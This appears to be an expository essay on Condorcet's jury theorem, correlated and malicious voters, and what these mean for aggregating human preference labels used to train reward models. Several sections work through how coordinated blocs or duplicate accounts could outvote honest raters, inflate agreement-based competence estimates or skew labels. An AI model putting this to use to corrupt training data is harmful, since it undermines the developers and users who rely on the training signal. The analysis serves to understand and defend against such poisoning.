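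This is because the average competence of n randomly drawn voters differs from one half by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. Arrhenius and Markström show that accuracy still tends to 1 if the group's edge over one half shrinks more slowly than that. An edge that comes only from a lucky draw shrinks too fast, so it stays about as large as the random variation in the vote share. If competence is spread evenly, a large group whose average is one standard deviation better than expected is right about 76% of the time, and a group one standard deviation worse is right about 24% of the time, whether the group has a thousand voters or a million.

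The argument depends heavily on the distribution of competence it assumes. If average competence is even slightly above one half, the majority of a large group is almost surely right, and if it is slightly below, the majority is almost surely wrong. Researchers can measure the average when a task has an answer key. Zheng and colleagues had 128 Mechanical Turk workers judge whether tweets were positive, and the workers averaged 71% correct, with only about a tenth below 60%, so an assumed average of one half would be far too pessimistic for that task. Nobody can run the same check on a task without an answer key, so the theorem's conclusion for such a task rests on an assumption about competence.

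Romaniega Sancho also shows that weighting votes can restore the conclusion for almost any spread of competence, even if the organiser measures competence with some error. The weights run from 1 up to a fixed maximum, so no one loses their vote or has it counted for the other side, as could happen under the log-odds rule. For example, suppose competence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a correct vote counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1. Voters above one half contribute +0.5 on average and voters below it −0.5, so the two halves cancel. If the better half get two votes each, the average contribution becomes +0.25 per person, and the correct option's lead grows in proportion to n, as in Condorcet's original case.

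### Letting unsure voters abstain

Voters could also judge their own competence. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a jury theorem for agents that abstain when they are unsure. The theorem applies to any voter, though Karge has groups of language models in mind as one use. Each agent answers practice questions, learns after each one whether it was right, and updates an estimate of its own competence. It votes on the real question only if it is confident enough that its p exceeds one half. An agent that starts with no opinion about its competence and then gets three questions right and two wrong would estimate about a two in three chance that its p exceeds one half. It would vote if the required confidence were 50% and abstain if it were 75%.

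In Karge's simulations, half the agents had a competence of 0.75 and the other half 0.35, an average of 0.55. With 19 practice questions and a threshold of 50%, an agent votes if it got at least ten right. About 99% of the strong agents and about 9% of the weak ones qualify, so the average competence of those who vote rises to about 0.72. For a group of 50, this raises the chance of a correct majority from about 73% to about 99%. Abstention also helped in Karge's simulations, except when the threshold was so high that many strong agents stayed silent.

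The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than these results because it has to hold in the worst case. For the same 50 agents, it guarantees only a 17% chance of a correct majority. As the group grows, the chance still tends to 1, as long as the average competence of all agents stays above one half by a fixed margin and competent agents always keep some minimum chance of voting.

Karge assumes that the agents' private judgements are independent and leaves correlated ones to future work. The scheme also works only if agents get reliable feedback and act on it. It would lead honest raters to abstain when they lack the competence to judge, but a rater who votes to secure a particular result has no reason to abstain.

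### Choosing the jury

Cao, She and colleagues (2012), in *Whom to Ask?*, treated jury selection as an optimisation problem for people who ask yes-or-no questions of users on services like Twitter. Each candidate juror has an error rate, which is one minus their competence, and may ask for payment. The goal is to find the group whose majority is least likely to be wrong, within the asker's budget.

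If everyone works for free, the best jury of any given size consists of the most accurate candidates, because replacing a member with a more accurate one never makes the majority worse. The algorithm sorts the candidates by error rate, tries the best one, the best three, the best five and so on, and keeps the jury with the lowest error. The best size isn't obvious in advance. In Cao and colleagues' example, the seven candidates have error rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. Going from three members to five lowers the jury's error slightly, but going to seven raises it, even though the two added members are right more often than wrong.

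The problem is much harder when jurors must be paid. Cao and colleagues show that it belongs to a class of problems with no known fast, exact method, and they offer a shortcut that considers candidates in order of error rate times price. In their example, the organiser has $1 and cannot afford both the fourth and fifth candidates, who want $0.40 and $0.65. Hiring the two weakest candidates instead would raise the jury's error from 0.072 to 0.104, so the organiser does better with only three jurors.

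Zheng and colleagues accepted this framework but rejected its voting rule. They proved that for any chosen jury, no rule beats Bayesian voting, which amounts to the log-odds weights when both options start at even odds. Applying those weights to Cao and colleagues' seven candidates gives a different answer about whom to include:

| Jury | Error with a simple majority | Error with log-odds weights |
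|---|---|---|
| Best three | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Best five | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| All seven | 0.085 | 0.057 |

The two weakest candidates lower accuracy under a simple majority but raise it slightly when votes are weighted correctly. Zheng and colleagues prove that under their rule an extra member never lowers accuracy, so the only reason to exclude anyone is the cost of paying them. Excluding weak raters therefore corrects for a defect of majority voting, which has no other way to discount their votes.

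Weighted voting helps most when abilities are uneven. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a budget of 14 units pays for three people with competences of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, whose majority vote is right 84.5% of the time. Weighting adds nothing there because any two of them outweigh the third, so the weighted vote always matches the majority. In simulations with seven voters whose competence varied around 0.7, weighted voting was about ten percentage points more accurate than a simple majority.

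Zheng and colleagues also tested their predictions on the Mechanical Turk workers, who gave 20 answers for each of 600 tweets. The juries' actual accuracy closely matched the formula's predictions. The formula assumes independence, so the match suggests that these workers' votes were close to independent. The test was easy, though, because the researchers had calculated each worker's competence by comparing the same answers with the known truth.

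Both methods take competence as given and treat votes as independent, without checking whether two candidates vote alike. Cao and colleagues suggest estimating competence from how often other users repost someone's messages, but this measures popularity and would overrate accounts that repost one another. Zheng and colleagues use a worker's past answers.

Suppose a person with an error rate of 0.1 enters five accounts alongside the seven honest candidates, and all five always vote the same way. Cao and colleagues' formula treats them as five independent voters and predicts an error of 0.009 for a jury of the five, compared with 0.070 for the best honest jury. The algorithm would therefore select the five accounts, although their true error is still 0.1. Log-odds weights don't help either, because the five accounts have a combined weight of 11.0, against 7.5 for all seven honest candidates.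 The honest candidates could not outvote them whenever their owner pushed a wrong answer.

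## What happens when voters are not independent?

Honest voters who share information tend to be wrong at the same time, so adding more of them helps less than Condorcet's formula predicts. Coordinated voters who want the wrong answer do more damage, because they also lower the group's average competence. If their share is large enough, a bigger group with the same mix of voters is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

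### Shared causes

Votes can be correlated even when voters don't talk to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and stops them from communicating. The advisers have still read the same bank balance sheets and learned the same theories. If the balance sheets make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the advisers will make the same mistake. Even bad weather that gives them all headaches would make their votes correlated.

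For any given evidence, theories and weather, the advisers' errors are independent, so a large group reliably reaches whatever verdict those circumstances favour. Suppose the evidence is sound nine times out of ten, and each adviser is right 80% of the time when it is sound and 20% of the time when it is misleading. One adviser is then right 74% of the time overall, and a majority of three 82%. A very large group is right 90% of the time and can't do better, because misleading evidence leads almost any large majority to the wrong verdict. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

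On some questions, one answer is also easier to recognise. If guilt is easier to detect than innocence, jurors tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty, as Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems*, a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Social Epistemology*. Defining independence conditional on the correct answer removes this correlation, but not the correlation that arises because some cases are harder than others.

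### The effective number of voters

The correlation ρ between two voters measures how strongly their errors go together, from 0 for independent voters to 1 for voters who are always right or wrong together. Count a correct vote as 1 and a wrong vote as 0, so that each vote has variance σ² = p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

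variance of the share = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For m independent voters the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of voters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When votes have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the average vote of a group of 100 has the same variance as that of about nine independent voters (100/10.9). As the group grows, the equivalent number of independent voters approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation it never exceeds ten.

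| Actual voters | Effective number, ρ = 0.01 | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 25 | 20.2 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews a result by Kaniovski that groups with the same competence and pairwise correlation can have very different majority accuracy.

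Two large crowds can both have p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1 but differ widely in how often the majority is right. In one crowd, voters are right 84.5% of the time on half the questions and 55.5% of the time on the other half. Both figures are above one half, so the majority is almost always right. In the other crowd, voters are right 80% of the time on about two thirds of the questions and 49% of the time on the rest, so the majority is wrong on nearly a third of all questions.

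Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that works for any pattern of dependence. The majority can be wrong only if the share of correct votes falls below its average, p, by at least p − 1/2. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its average, caps the probability of such a shortfall at the variance of the share divided by (p − 1/2)². For independent voters with p = 0.7, the cap is 5.25/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. If the correlation between votes is ρ = 0.1, the cap never falls below 0.525, so it guarantees very little.

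Peleg and Zamir prove that when the variance doesn't vanish, accuracy can approach 1 only if average competence is at least one half plus the remaining variance. At ρ = 0.1, accuracy therefore can't approach 1 for any crowd with p below about 0.525. The crowd with the 49% questions shows that meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that accuracy approaches 1.

### One influential source

Much of the research on dependent voters uses a model with an "opinion leader", which could be a commentator, an advertising campaign or any other shared influence. Each voter copies the leader's choice with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgement. Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced the model in 1989 with a leader as competent as the voters, and Spiekermann and Goodin later allowed the leader's competence to differ from theirs.

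Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates the leader's influence into ordinary correlation. Two voters are linked only when both copy the leader, which happens with probability π². If the leader is right with probability q, the covariance between any two votes is

π² × q(1 − q)

When the leader and the voters are equally competent, dividing the covariance of two votes by the variance of a vote gives a correlation of ρ = π², where π is the probability that a voter copies the leader. If each voter copies the leader 30% of the time, the correlation is only 0.09, but this still limits a crowd of any size to the equivalent of 11 independent voters.

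The majority's accuracy depends on whether the voters can overrule a mistaken leader. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by not copying and then judging correctly, which has probability (1 − π)p. If this is above one half, a large group outvotes the leader's error. If it is below one half, the group is wrong whenever the leader is. The dividing line is

π = 1 − 1/(2p)

For p = 0.7, the copying threshold is 28.6%. Suppose the leader is also right 70% of the time. If voters copy the leader 25% of the time, the majority vote of a large group is almost always right. If they copy 30% of the time, it is right only 70% of the time, no better than one voter. The correlation between voters rises only from 0.0625 to 0.09, so an organiser would need a precise estimate of it to know whether the group is above or below the threshold.

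Karge extends this to more than two options, using the margin d by which voters on average favour the correct option over any other. Accuracy still tends to 1 if π is below d/(d + 1). For two options, d is 2p − 1, which gives the same threshold as before. In Karge's example, 100 voters choose among five options with a margin of 0.3, a leader who is right half the time and π = 0.1. The formula gives a lower bound of 48% on the chance of a correct result, compared with 87% for two options and otherwise the same numbers.

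### Correlation that fades as the group grows

Krishna Ladha proved several versions of the jury theorem for correlated voters in the 1990s. In 1992 he showed that the majority's accuracy still tends to 1 if the average correlation is small enough. When correlations are negative, so that one voter's error makes another's less likely, the majority is more accurate because mistakes cancel out more often. Ladha took this as an argument for free speech, since exposure to opposing views should make people's errors less alike.

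Ladha's 1993 paper covers interchangeable voters, whose votes depend on a shared factor that makes all of them more or less likely to be right. The majority can still be right more often than a single voter under broad conditions, but its advantage shrinks as votes become more correlated.

Opinions can also spread from voter to voter. Berg and Ladha modelled this as drawing balls from an urn, with one colour for correct votes and another for wrong ones. Suppose the urn starts with seven correct balls and three wrong ones, and each ball drawn goes back in with another of the same colour, so that each vote influences all later ones. The first voter is right 70% of the time, and the majority of a very large group is right 91% of the time. Accuracy doesn't approach 1 as the group grows, because early wrong votes can leave the urn with a lasting majority of wrong balls.

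Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, gives a much more general theorem. It covers any voting rule whose result depends only on the average of the votes, including majority voting and rules for choosing among many options or estimating a number. For a majority vote between two options, the conditions are that every voter's competence exceeds one half by some fixed margin, and that the average covariance between pairs of voters shrinks to zero as the group grows. The probability of a correct result then tends to 1. (For votes that can vary without limit, such as numerical estimates, the average variance must also grow more slowly than the group.)

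The covariance condition allows strong correlations as long as they are confined to small groups. Suppose voters belong to circles of 21 friends, and each voter has a correlation of 0.3 with each of the other 20 members and zero with outsiders. The correlations add 20 × 0.3 = 6 to the denominator of the effective number, however many voters there are. So n voters are equivalent to n/7 independent ones, and 1,000 voters count as about 143. The effective number grows without limit as voters are added.

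Pivato proves that this works for social networks in general if voters are correlated only with their direct contacts and the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. It can fail if everyone is connected to a fixed fraction of everyone else.

Duplicate accounts can be local or global in the same sense. If every owner runs five accounts that always vote alike, n accounts are equivalent to n/5 independent voters, and adding more owners can make up for the loss. If one person runs a fifth of all the accounts, the variance from that person's votes never averages out, and the whole crowd is equivalent to at most 25 independent voters. If the other owners are honest and have competence 0.7, the majority vote of a large crowd would still overrule this person's mistakes, because about 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of all votes would be correct.

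Braha and de Aguiar simulated voters who start with no knowledge and repeatedly copy or oppose people they meet, including a few leaders who never change their minds. Networks with highly connected hubs produced more strongly correlated votes and less accurate majorities than ring-shaped networks, where influence travels mainly between neighbours. Discussion could also make the majority less accurate than if voters had listened only to the leaders.

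### Voters who are always wrong

Covariance does not measure the harm from voters who deliberately choose the wrong answer every time. Pivato points out that two perfectly reliable voters always agree but have zero covariance, because neither ever departs from their expected vote. The same is true of two voters who are always wrong. Given the correct answer, their votes are certain, so they satisfy the formal definition of independence even if they coordinated them.

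The harm appears in the group's average competence instead. Let a share s of voters always choose wrongly, while the rest vote independently with competence p. The average competence is (1 − s)p, so by Owen and colleagues' theorem about averages, a large majority fails once this drops below one half, that is, once s exceeds

1 − 1/(2p)

This is the same line as for the opinion leader, because in both cases a fraction of the votes is wrong together, although a leader is sometimes right.

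| Competence of the honest voters | Share of always-wrong voters that defeats a large majority |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 9.1% |
| 0.6 | 16.7% |
| 0.7 | 28.6% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 44.4% |
| 1 | 50% |

Attackers need half the votes only if honest voters never make mistakes. On hard questions, where honest voters are barely better than chance, a tenth of the votes can be enough. Random clickers are much less dangerous because they pull average accuracy toward one half but never below it. The majority in a large enough group can still be right unless everyone clicks at random.

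In a panel of five honest voters, each right with probability p = 0.7, the majority is right with probability 0.837. If one of the five always votes wrongly, at least three of the other four must be right, and the probability falls to 0.652. With two such voters, all three honest ones must be right, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and with three the majority is always wrong.

| Panel size | No attackers | About 20% attackers | About 40% attackers |
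|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.652 | 0.343 |
| 25 | 0.983 | 0.772 | 0.127 |
| 101 | over 0.999 | 0.931 | 0.011 |

Below the 28.6% line, a bigger panel dilutes the attack. Above it, a bigger panel makes the attack more reliable.

The threshold is exact only for large groups. Owen and colleagues give an example with three voters who are each right 80% of the time and two who are never right. Their average competence is 48%, but the majority is right 51.2% of the time. A platform that fills panels at random can't control how many attackers each one gets. If 20% of a large pool are attackers, some panels of five will have none and others two or three. Overall, the majority will be right 61.1% of the time.

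Real attackers have little reason to be wrong every time, because an organiser who noticed could reverse their votes. Attackers who care about only a few questions can vote honestly on all the others. They would then have an excellent record, and their share of the votes would matter only on the questions they target.

### From competence to honesty

Wang, Muller and Sun (2024) argue in *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information* that a malicious voter has no fixed competence to estimate, because such a voter can adapt to the voting rule. Suppose A is the correct option, voter 1 honestly chooses A and voter 2 maliciously chooses B. If the organiser lets voter 3 break the tie, a malicious voter 3 chooses B. If the organiser expects this and does the opposite of what voter 3 recommends, voter 3 chooses A, and the organiser still ends up with B.

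Wang and colleagues therefore replace the probability that a voter is correct with the probability that a voter is honest. Honest voters always report the correct option. Malicious voters know the organiser's rule, may report anything, and may work together. The organiser wants to guarantee the highest possible accuracy whatever the malicious voters do.

A *realisation* is one possible set of honest voters. Three voters have eight realisations, from none honest to all honest. For a given realisation and correct option, the *attack space* is the set of vote patterns that could occur. For example, if the options are A, B and C, A is correct, and voters 1 and 2 are honest, the possible patterns are AAA, AAB and AAC. A rule protects a realisation if it returns the correct option for every pattern in the attack space, whichever option is correct. The rule's guaranteed accuracy is the total probability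 of the realisations it protects.

Their central theorem is that a single rule can protect every set in a family of possible sets of honest voters if and only if every two sets in the family share at least one voter.

Suppose three voters vote A, B, B. The correct answer is A if only voter 1 is honest, and B if only voters 2 and 3 are. The organiser sees the same votes in both cases and can give only one answer, so no rule can be right in both. The same argument applies to any two possible sets of honest voters with no member in common, since each set could vote unanimously for a different option.

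For the other direction, take the family {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, in which every two sets overlap. The organiser looks for a set in the family whose members all agree and chooses their answer. Two such sets can't have different answers, because they share a voter who cast only one vote. If one of the sets is honest, its members all report the correct option, so the organiser chooses it. This rule is majority voting. The family of all sets that contain voter 1 also meets the condition, and its rule is to follow voter 1.

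Each family protects four of the eight realisations, and no rule can protect more than half, because a set and its complement (everyone outside the set) never overlap. The organiser therefore can't tell from votes alone whether a group or its complement is honest. If 60 voters choose A and 40 choose B, the votes are consistent with either the 60 or the 40 being honest. Asking more questions doesn't help if both groups stay united. The organiser needs outside information, such as a reason to believe that most voters are honest, or a few trusted labels.

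The problem remains even if honest voters make mistakes. Suppose there are two equally large groups whose members all vote independently. Members of one group choose the correct option 70% of the time, and members of the other choose the wrong option 70% of the time. If the correct and wrong answers were swapped, the accurate group would become the inaccurate one and vice versa, but the pattern of votes would be the same. A program could therefore separate the groups perfectly and still be unable to tell from the votes which one to remove.

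### The best rule, and the problem of collusion

If the organiser knows how likely each voter is to be honest, and these probabilities are independent, no rule does better than Wang and colleagues' Most Probable Realisation rule. Under this rule, the organiser considers every set of honest voters that could have produced the votes and trusts the most probable one.

Take three voters who are honest with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The probability that only voter 1 is honest is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096. The other realisations work the same way:

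| Possible honest set | Probability | Complement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.336 | nobody | 0.024 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.224 | 3 | 0.036 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.144 | 2 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 2 and 3 | 0.084 |

A rule can protect at most one set in each row, so the best rule always protects the more probable one. That rule follows voter 1 and guarantees an accuracy of 0.336 + 0.224 + 0.144 + 0.096 = 0.800. Majority voting instead protects voters 2 and 3 in the last row and guarantees 0.788.

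When every voter is more likely honest than not, the rule gives the same answers as a majority vote that weights each voter by the log-odds of their honesty rather than their competence. If all voters are also equally likely to be honest, it becomes a simple majority. *Provably Robust Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Sources of Information* (Muller, Wang and Sun, 2020) had already covered this special case. With five voters who are each honest with probability 0.8, the majority is correct at least 94.2% of the time, whatever the malicious voters do. Condorcet's formula gives this minimum when the probability of honesty replaces competence.

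The two rules differ for voters who are probably malicious, because log-odds weights count their votes toward the other option. Wang and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit this when three voters have honesty probabilities of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.42. Suppose voter 1 chooses B and voter 2 chooses A. With log-odds weights, B wins if voter 3 votes for A, and A wins if voter 3 votes for B. Voter 3, the least trusted, can therefore decide the result by voting against the option they want. The Most Probable Realisation rule ignores voter 3.

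The rule allows malicious voters to coordinate their votes, but it assumes that each voter's honesty is independent of the others'. If one account turns out to belong to an attacker with many accounts, the other accounts become more suspect, so multiplying separate probabilities of honesty gives the wrong answer.

Suppose accounts 1 and 2 belong to different people, each honest with probability 0.7, and accounts 3, 4 and 5 belong to one person who is honest with probability 0.6. When the third person's accounts agree, they form a majority of the five, so a majority vote guarantees a correct result with probability only 0.6. Giving each person one vote raises this to 0.742, but an organiser can do so only if they know which accounts belong to the same person.

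For general patterns of collusion, Wang and colleagues prove that finding the best rule is NP-hard, so there is no known fast, exact method, just as there is none for choosing paid jurors. The problem can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each possible honest set and a line between any two sets that share a voter. By the central theorem, a rule can protect a group of sets only if every pair of their dots is connected. Finding the most probable such group is a version of the maximum clique problem, which is known to be hard. The number of dots also doubles with each added voter, from eight with three voters to over a million with 20.

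The Most Probable Realisation rule is still optimal if adding an honest voter to a set never makes the set less probable. Wang and colleagues tested several shortcuts on randomly generated patterns of collusion among 3 to 11 voters. A method that starts with one family of sets and repeatedly makes the most useful swap generally did best, and simple majority voting did clearly worse than the alternatives.

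Choosing at random among well-supported options can beat every fixed rule. In one example with 11 voters, there is a 12% chance that all are honest, a 55% chance that exactly ten are, and a 33% chance that exactly four are. The best fixed rule guarantees 79% accuracy. Picking at random among the options with at least four supporters guarantees 83.5%, because at most two options can have that much support and an attacker can't predict which will be chosen.

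All these guarantees require the organiser to know the probability of each possible honest set. Wang and colleagues leave others to estimate these probabilities, but mention that one way is to use clustering to identify possible groups of attackers.

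## Does the theorem apply to preference labels?

Condorcet's theorem describes a group voting on one question with a correct answer. Preference labels fit that description only when several raters judge the same pair by the same standard. Usually one rater judges each pair, and the reward model pools labels from thousands of similar pairs. Pooling averages out scattered mistakes, but a small group can still outvote everyone else on a narrow topic.

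### What makes a label correct

A rater's competence, p, has no meaning until someone defines "correct". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They can give evidence, either about a plain fact or about what a community believes and prefers. Or they can have the authority to decide, as representatives of the public.

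If the question is factual, such as which answer gives the right date for a battle, p is the probability that a rater chooses correctly, as it was for Condorcet's voters. Coyne accepts that Condorcet-style reasoning may justify combining several votes into one verdict in such cases. But developers mostly collect preferences on questions without an answer key, so they often can't check that p is above one half.

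Compliance with written instructions also gives p a clear meaning, and developers can measure it. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. According to Coyne, they tended to reject raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If the correct label is whatever the designers would have chosen, they can label a sample themselves and count a rater's mistakes. A large jury of competent, independent raters will then reach the designers' verdict, whether or not it is a good one.

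"Correct" could also mean whatever most of a population prefers. If 60% of users prefer answer A, a randomly chosen user picks the correct option with probability 0.6. Competence is then above one half by definition unless opinion is evenly split, and the theorem becomes the familiar fact that a larger random poll is more likely to find the majority's choice. The sample has to be representative, though, and removing people because they vote alike can make it less so. Coyne adds that a single verdict summarizes community standards poorly, because the split itself is what needs to be estimated. A majority label discards the split, but the Bradley–Terry loss keeps it when applied to individual votes. A 60–40 vote, for example, gives a score gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

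If raters have authority to decide, they aren't trying to match any independent answer, so p has no meaning and the theorem doesn't apply. Coyne thinks such authority could come from being a random or representative selection of the public, with the designers' consent. Anyone who wants to exclude some of these raters would need an argument about fairness, because accuracy isn't the aim.

Many project organisers mix these roles without saying so. OpenAI told its raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could reasonably take this as a request to apply company policy, community standards or a personal opinion. If two raters disagree because they applied different standards, neither has necessarily made a mistake. An organiser who wants to rely on the theorem should first tell all raters which question to answer.

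### Ties and starting odds

Condorcet assumed exactly two options, but many rating interfaces also allow a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded the one who agreed least with the others. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one answer. Dropping ties restores the two options but also removes many of the closest pairs, so the measured competence no longer describes the whole task.

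Some versions of the theorem, including the one Owen and colleagues give, also assume that each option is equally likely to be correct. Shuffling the order of the answers satisfies this assumption. In the HelpSteer3 data, Wang and colleagues found an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so neither position had a noticeable advantage. Jha (2026) reports in *Whose Gold?* that labels in the MultiPref dataset favour the second answer by 1.78 to 1. This imbalance is harmless if raters are equally competent whichever position holds the better answer, but it is a problem if they tend to choose the second answer regardless of quality.

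### Estimating competence from agreement

Without an answer key, an organiser can try to estimate p from how often raters agree. Suppose two raters have the same competence and make mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a is:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two raters agree on 73% of pairs (a = 0.73), then 2a − 1 is 0.46, its square root is about 0.68, and their accuracy p is about 0.84. The equation has a second solution, 0.16, because two raters who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right. Choosing 0.84 assumes that the raters do better than chance. If agreement is below 50%, the equation has no solution, and either at least one of the assumptions is false or the sample is too small.

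Researchers often report Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance. When each option wins about half the time, κ is roughly 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which two raters agree, so p, the probability that a rater is correct, is roughly (1 + √κ)/2.

Agreement rates differ considerably across recent datasets. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, raters agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person judged. In *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, agreement was close to 80% on 300 samples.

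| Source | Agreement | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| *ReFigBench* | 59.1% | 0.71 |
| *TaP* | about 80% | about 0.89 |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, when both raters chose a side | κ = 0.68 | about 0.91 |

These values are all well above one half, which is encouraging for the theorem. If the human raters in *TaP* had a competence of 0.89 and made independent mistakes, a majority of three would be right about 97% of the time. The *ReFigBench* estimate is much less certain, because sampling error alone puts the agreement rate between about 51% and 67%, which corresponds to a p between 0.58 and 0.79. Ties were also common there, and counting any of them as disagreements would make the estimate of p too low.

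Other problems, such as uneven difficulty, make p look too high. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that everyone is right, and the other half are so close that everyone guesses. Raters agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, or 75% overall. The formula then gives a p of 0.85, but the true average is 0.75. Adding raters would not help on the hard pairs, where p is exactly 0.5.

Cleaning the data before measuring agreement has a similar effect. HelpSteer3's κ of 0.89 was measured after cleaning and also gives partial credit for near-agreement, so it can't go into the formula. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs where the rater called one answer "much better", because repeat judgements of the closer pairs were so inconsistent. This makes the test cleaner, but competence on those pairs is weak evidence of competence on close ones.

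Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. In general, agreement depends on each rater's error rate, e₁ and e₂, and on e₁₂, the chance that both are wrong on the same pair:

a = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

If two raters are each wrong on 30% of pairs and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 9% of pairs. They agree on 58%, and the formula correctly gives a p of 0.70. If they instead share a bias toward confident answers and are both wrong on 20% of pairs, they agree on 80%, and the formula gives 0.89, even though each rater is still right on only 70%.

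The language models that labelled data for *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which would imply a p of about 0.95. The agreement rate can't show whether they are that accurate or share mistakes. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) criticises an earlier attempt to estimate error rates from agreement alone. On a finite test, a judge's accuracy is a ratio of two whole numbers, so if the calculation leaves an irrational square root, the judges' errors on that test were not exactly independent. For a sample of preference labels, the square-root formula can give only an approximation, even when its assumptions hold.

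Collusion inflates the estimate in the same way. Two accounts that always vote alike agree on 100% of pairs, so the formula gives them a p of 1 however bad their choices are. Suppose every rater in a large pool is right 70% of the time, and 40% of them belong to a bloc that always votes together. Two randomly chosen raters both belong to the bloc 16% of the time. Average agreement therefore rises from 58% to about 65%, and the estimated p from 0.70 to 0.77.

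If the same bloc always picks the worse answer, the pool's average competence is only 0.42. Average agreement is then 51%, and the formula's two solutions are 0.58 and 0.42. An organiser who assumes that raters are usually right will choose 0.58 and conclude that a bigger jury would help, when it would make the majority vote less accurate. Dropping the raters who agree least with the rest would remove honest raters first, because an honest rater agrees with a randomly chosen rater only 47% of the time, while a member of the bloc does so 58% of the time.

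### When nobody else votes

Most comparisons have only one label, so there is no majority vote for the theorem to describe. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgements of every response and found that many open datasets don't have them. If p, the probability that a rater is correct, is 0.7 and each pair has one label, 30% of the labels are wrong, and the theorem offers no way to correct them.

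Collecting enough labels for every pair would be expensive. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate how many labels per pair it takes to estimate, within ten percentage points, the share of people who prefer one answer. When the true share is between 30% and 70%, it takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on the share and the desired confidence level. Finding out which answer the majority prefers can take fewer labels, but it can take many more if opinion is nearly even.

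Reward models can learn from pairs that were each judged only once because they pool labels across comparisons. Suppose a thousand raters each judge one pair of explanations, all on different topics, and 70% choose the clearer one. The model can learn from this that raters usually prefer clearer explanations. If the raters' mistakes are random, they largely cancel out, as they do in a large jury. But unlike jurors, who all vote on the same case, these raters have in effect voted on a feature that many answers share.

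Experiments with random errors support this account. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated raters chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and noise changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Results still improved along a curve of the same shape, though the fit was slightly looser, and the researchers suspect that the noise averages out only with more comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a quarter of the labels with random ones, and the model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell only from 84.3% to 80.4%. With half the labels replaced, it was 75.7%.

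Accuracy can understate the damage from swapped labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in Anthropic's HH data. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, because the better answer still tended to score higher. The gap between the two answers' scores shrank much faster, halving at about 16% of labels swapped for one model and about 33% for a larger one.

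The Bradley–Terry formula gives a figure between the two measured values. If raters pick the better answer 70% of the time, randomly swapping 24% of the labels halves the score gap. When half the labels are swapped, they carry no information, and a standard Bradley–Terry reward model in *PaTaRM* (2025) fell to chance at that rate.

None of these random-error tests covers coordinated raters, who all push labels in the same direction. Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shifts, but they moved each affected label one step up or down the rating scale with equal probability, so those errors also tended to cancel out.

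### When reward models follow the majority

Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that reward modelling can follow majority preferences even when each pair of answers to a prompt has a label from only one rater. If one answer beats all the others in these labels, training gives it the highest score. If the labels put all the answers in a consistent order, the scores follow that order.

The proof compares each answer's wins in the data with its expected wins, which are the sum of the model's probabilities that it beats each rival. When training reaches the best fit, the two are equal. Since a higher score always means more expected wins, an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. An answer that beats every rival has the most wins, so it ranks first.

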